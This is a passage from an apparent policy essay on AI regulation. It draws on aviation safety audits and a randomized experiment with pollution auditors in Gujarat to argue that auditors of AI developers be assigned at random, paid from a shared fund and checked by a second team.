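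Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small developers, as the EU does when it reserves its heaviest duties for the largest models. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and a company near the threshold has a reason to stay just under it. Also, labs in Gan's model race less hard when there are fewer of them, so a rule that kept out newcomers might reduce the risk of catastrophe while raising prices and concentrating power.

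### Audits that worked

Aviation offers evidence that audits can be more than a formality. The airlines' trade association, IATA, has run a common safety audit since 2003. It reported that in 2024 airlines on its audit register had 0.92 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.70 for other airlines. IATA has an interest in showing that its audit works, and well-run airlines may be more likely to seek an audit, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the audit.

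The consequences of failing an aviation audit are easier to trace. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines properly. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States. They lost business every month the downgrade lasted, which gave the government a strong reason to act. Mexico changed its aviation law and strengthened its regulator, and it regained the top rating in September 2023. The audit led to changes in law and oversight, though this does not prove that flying in Mexico became safer.

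The best evidence on how to design an audit comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid, to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely than the others to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

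AI auditors lack some advantages that these inspectors had. An engineer can measure smoke from a chimney, and aviation regulators have learned from thousands of accidents, whereas developers still disagree about which tests show that a model is dangerous. But the Gujarat reforms mostly changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, and these changes do not require better science. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the factories did before the experiment. The task force could instead assign auditors at random from an approved list, pay them from a fund to which all six companies contribute, and have a second team repeat some of their tests.
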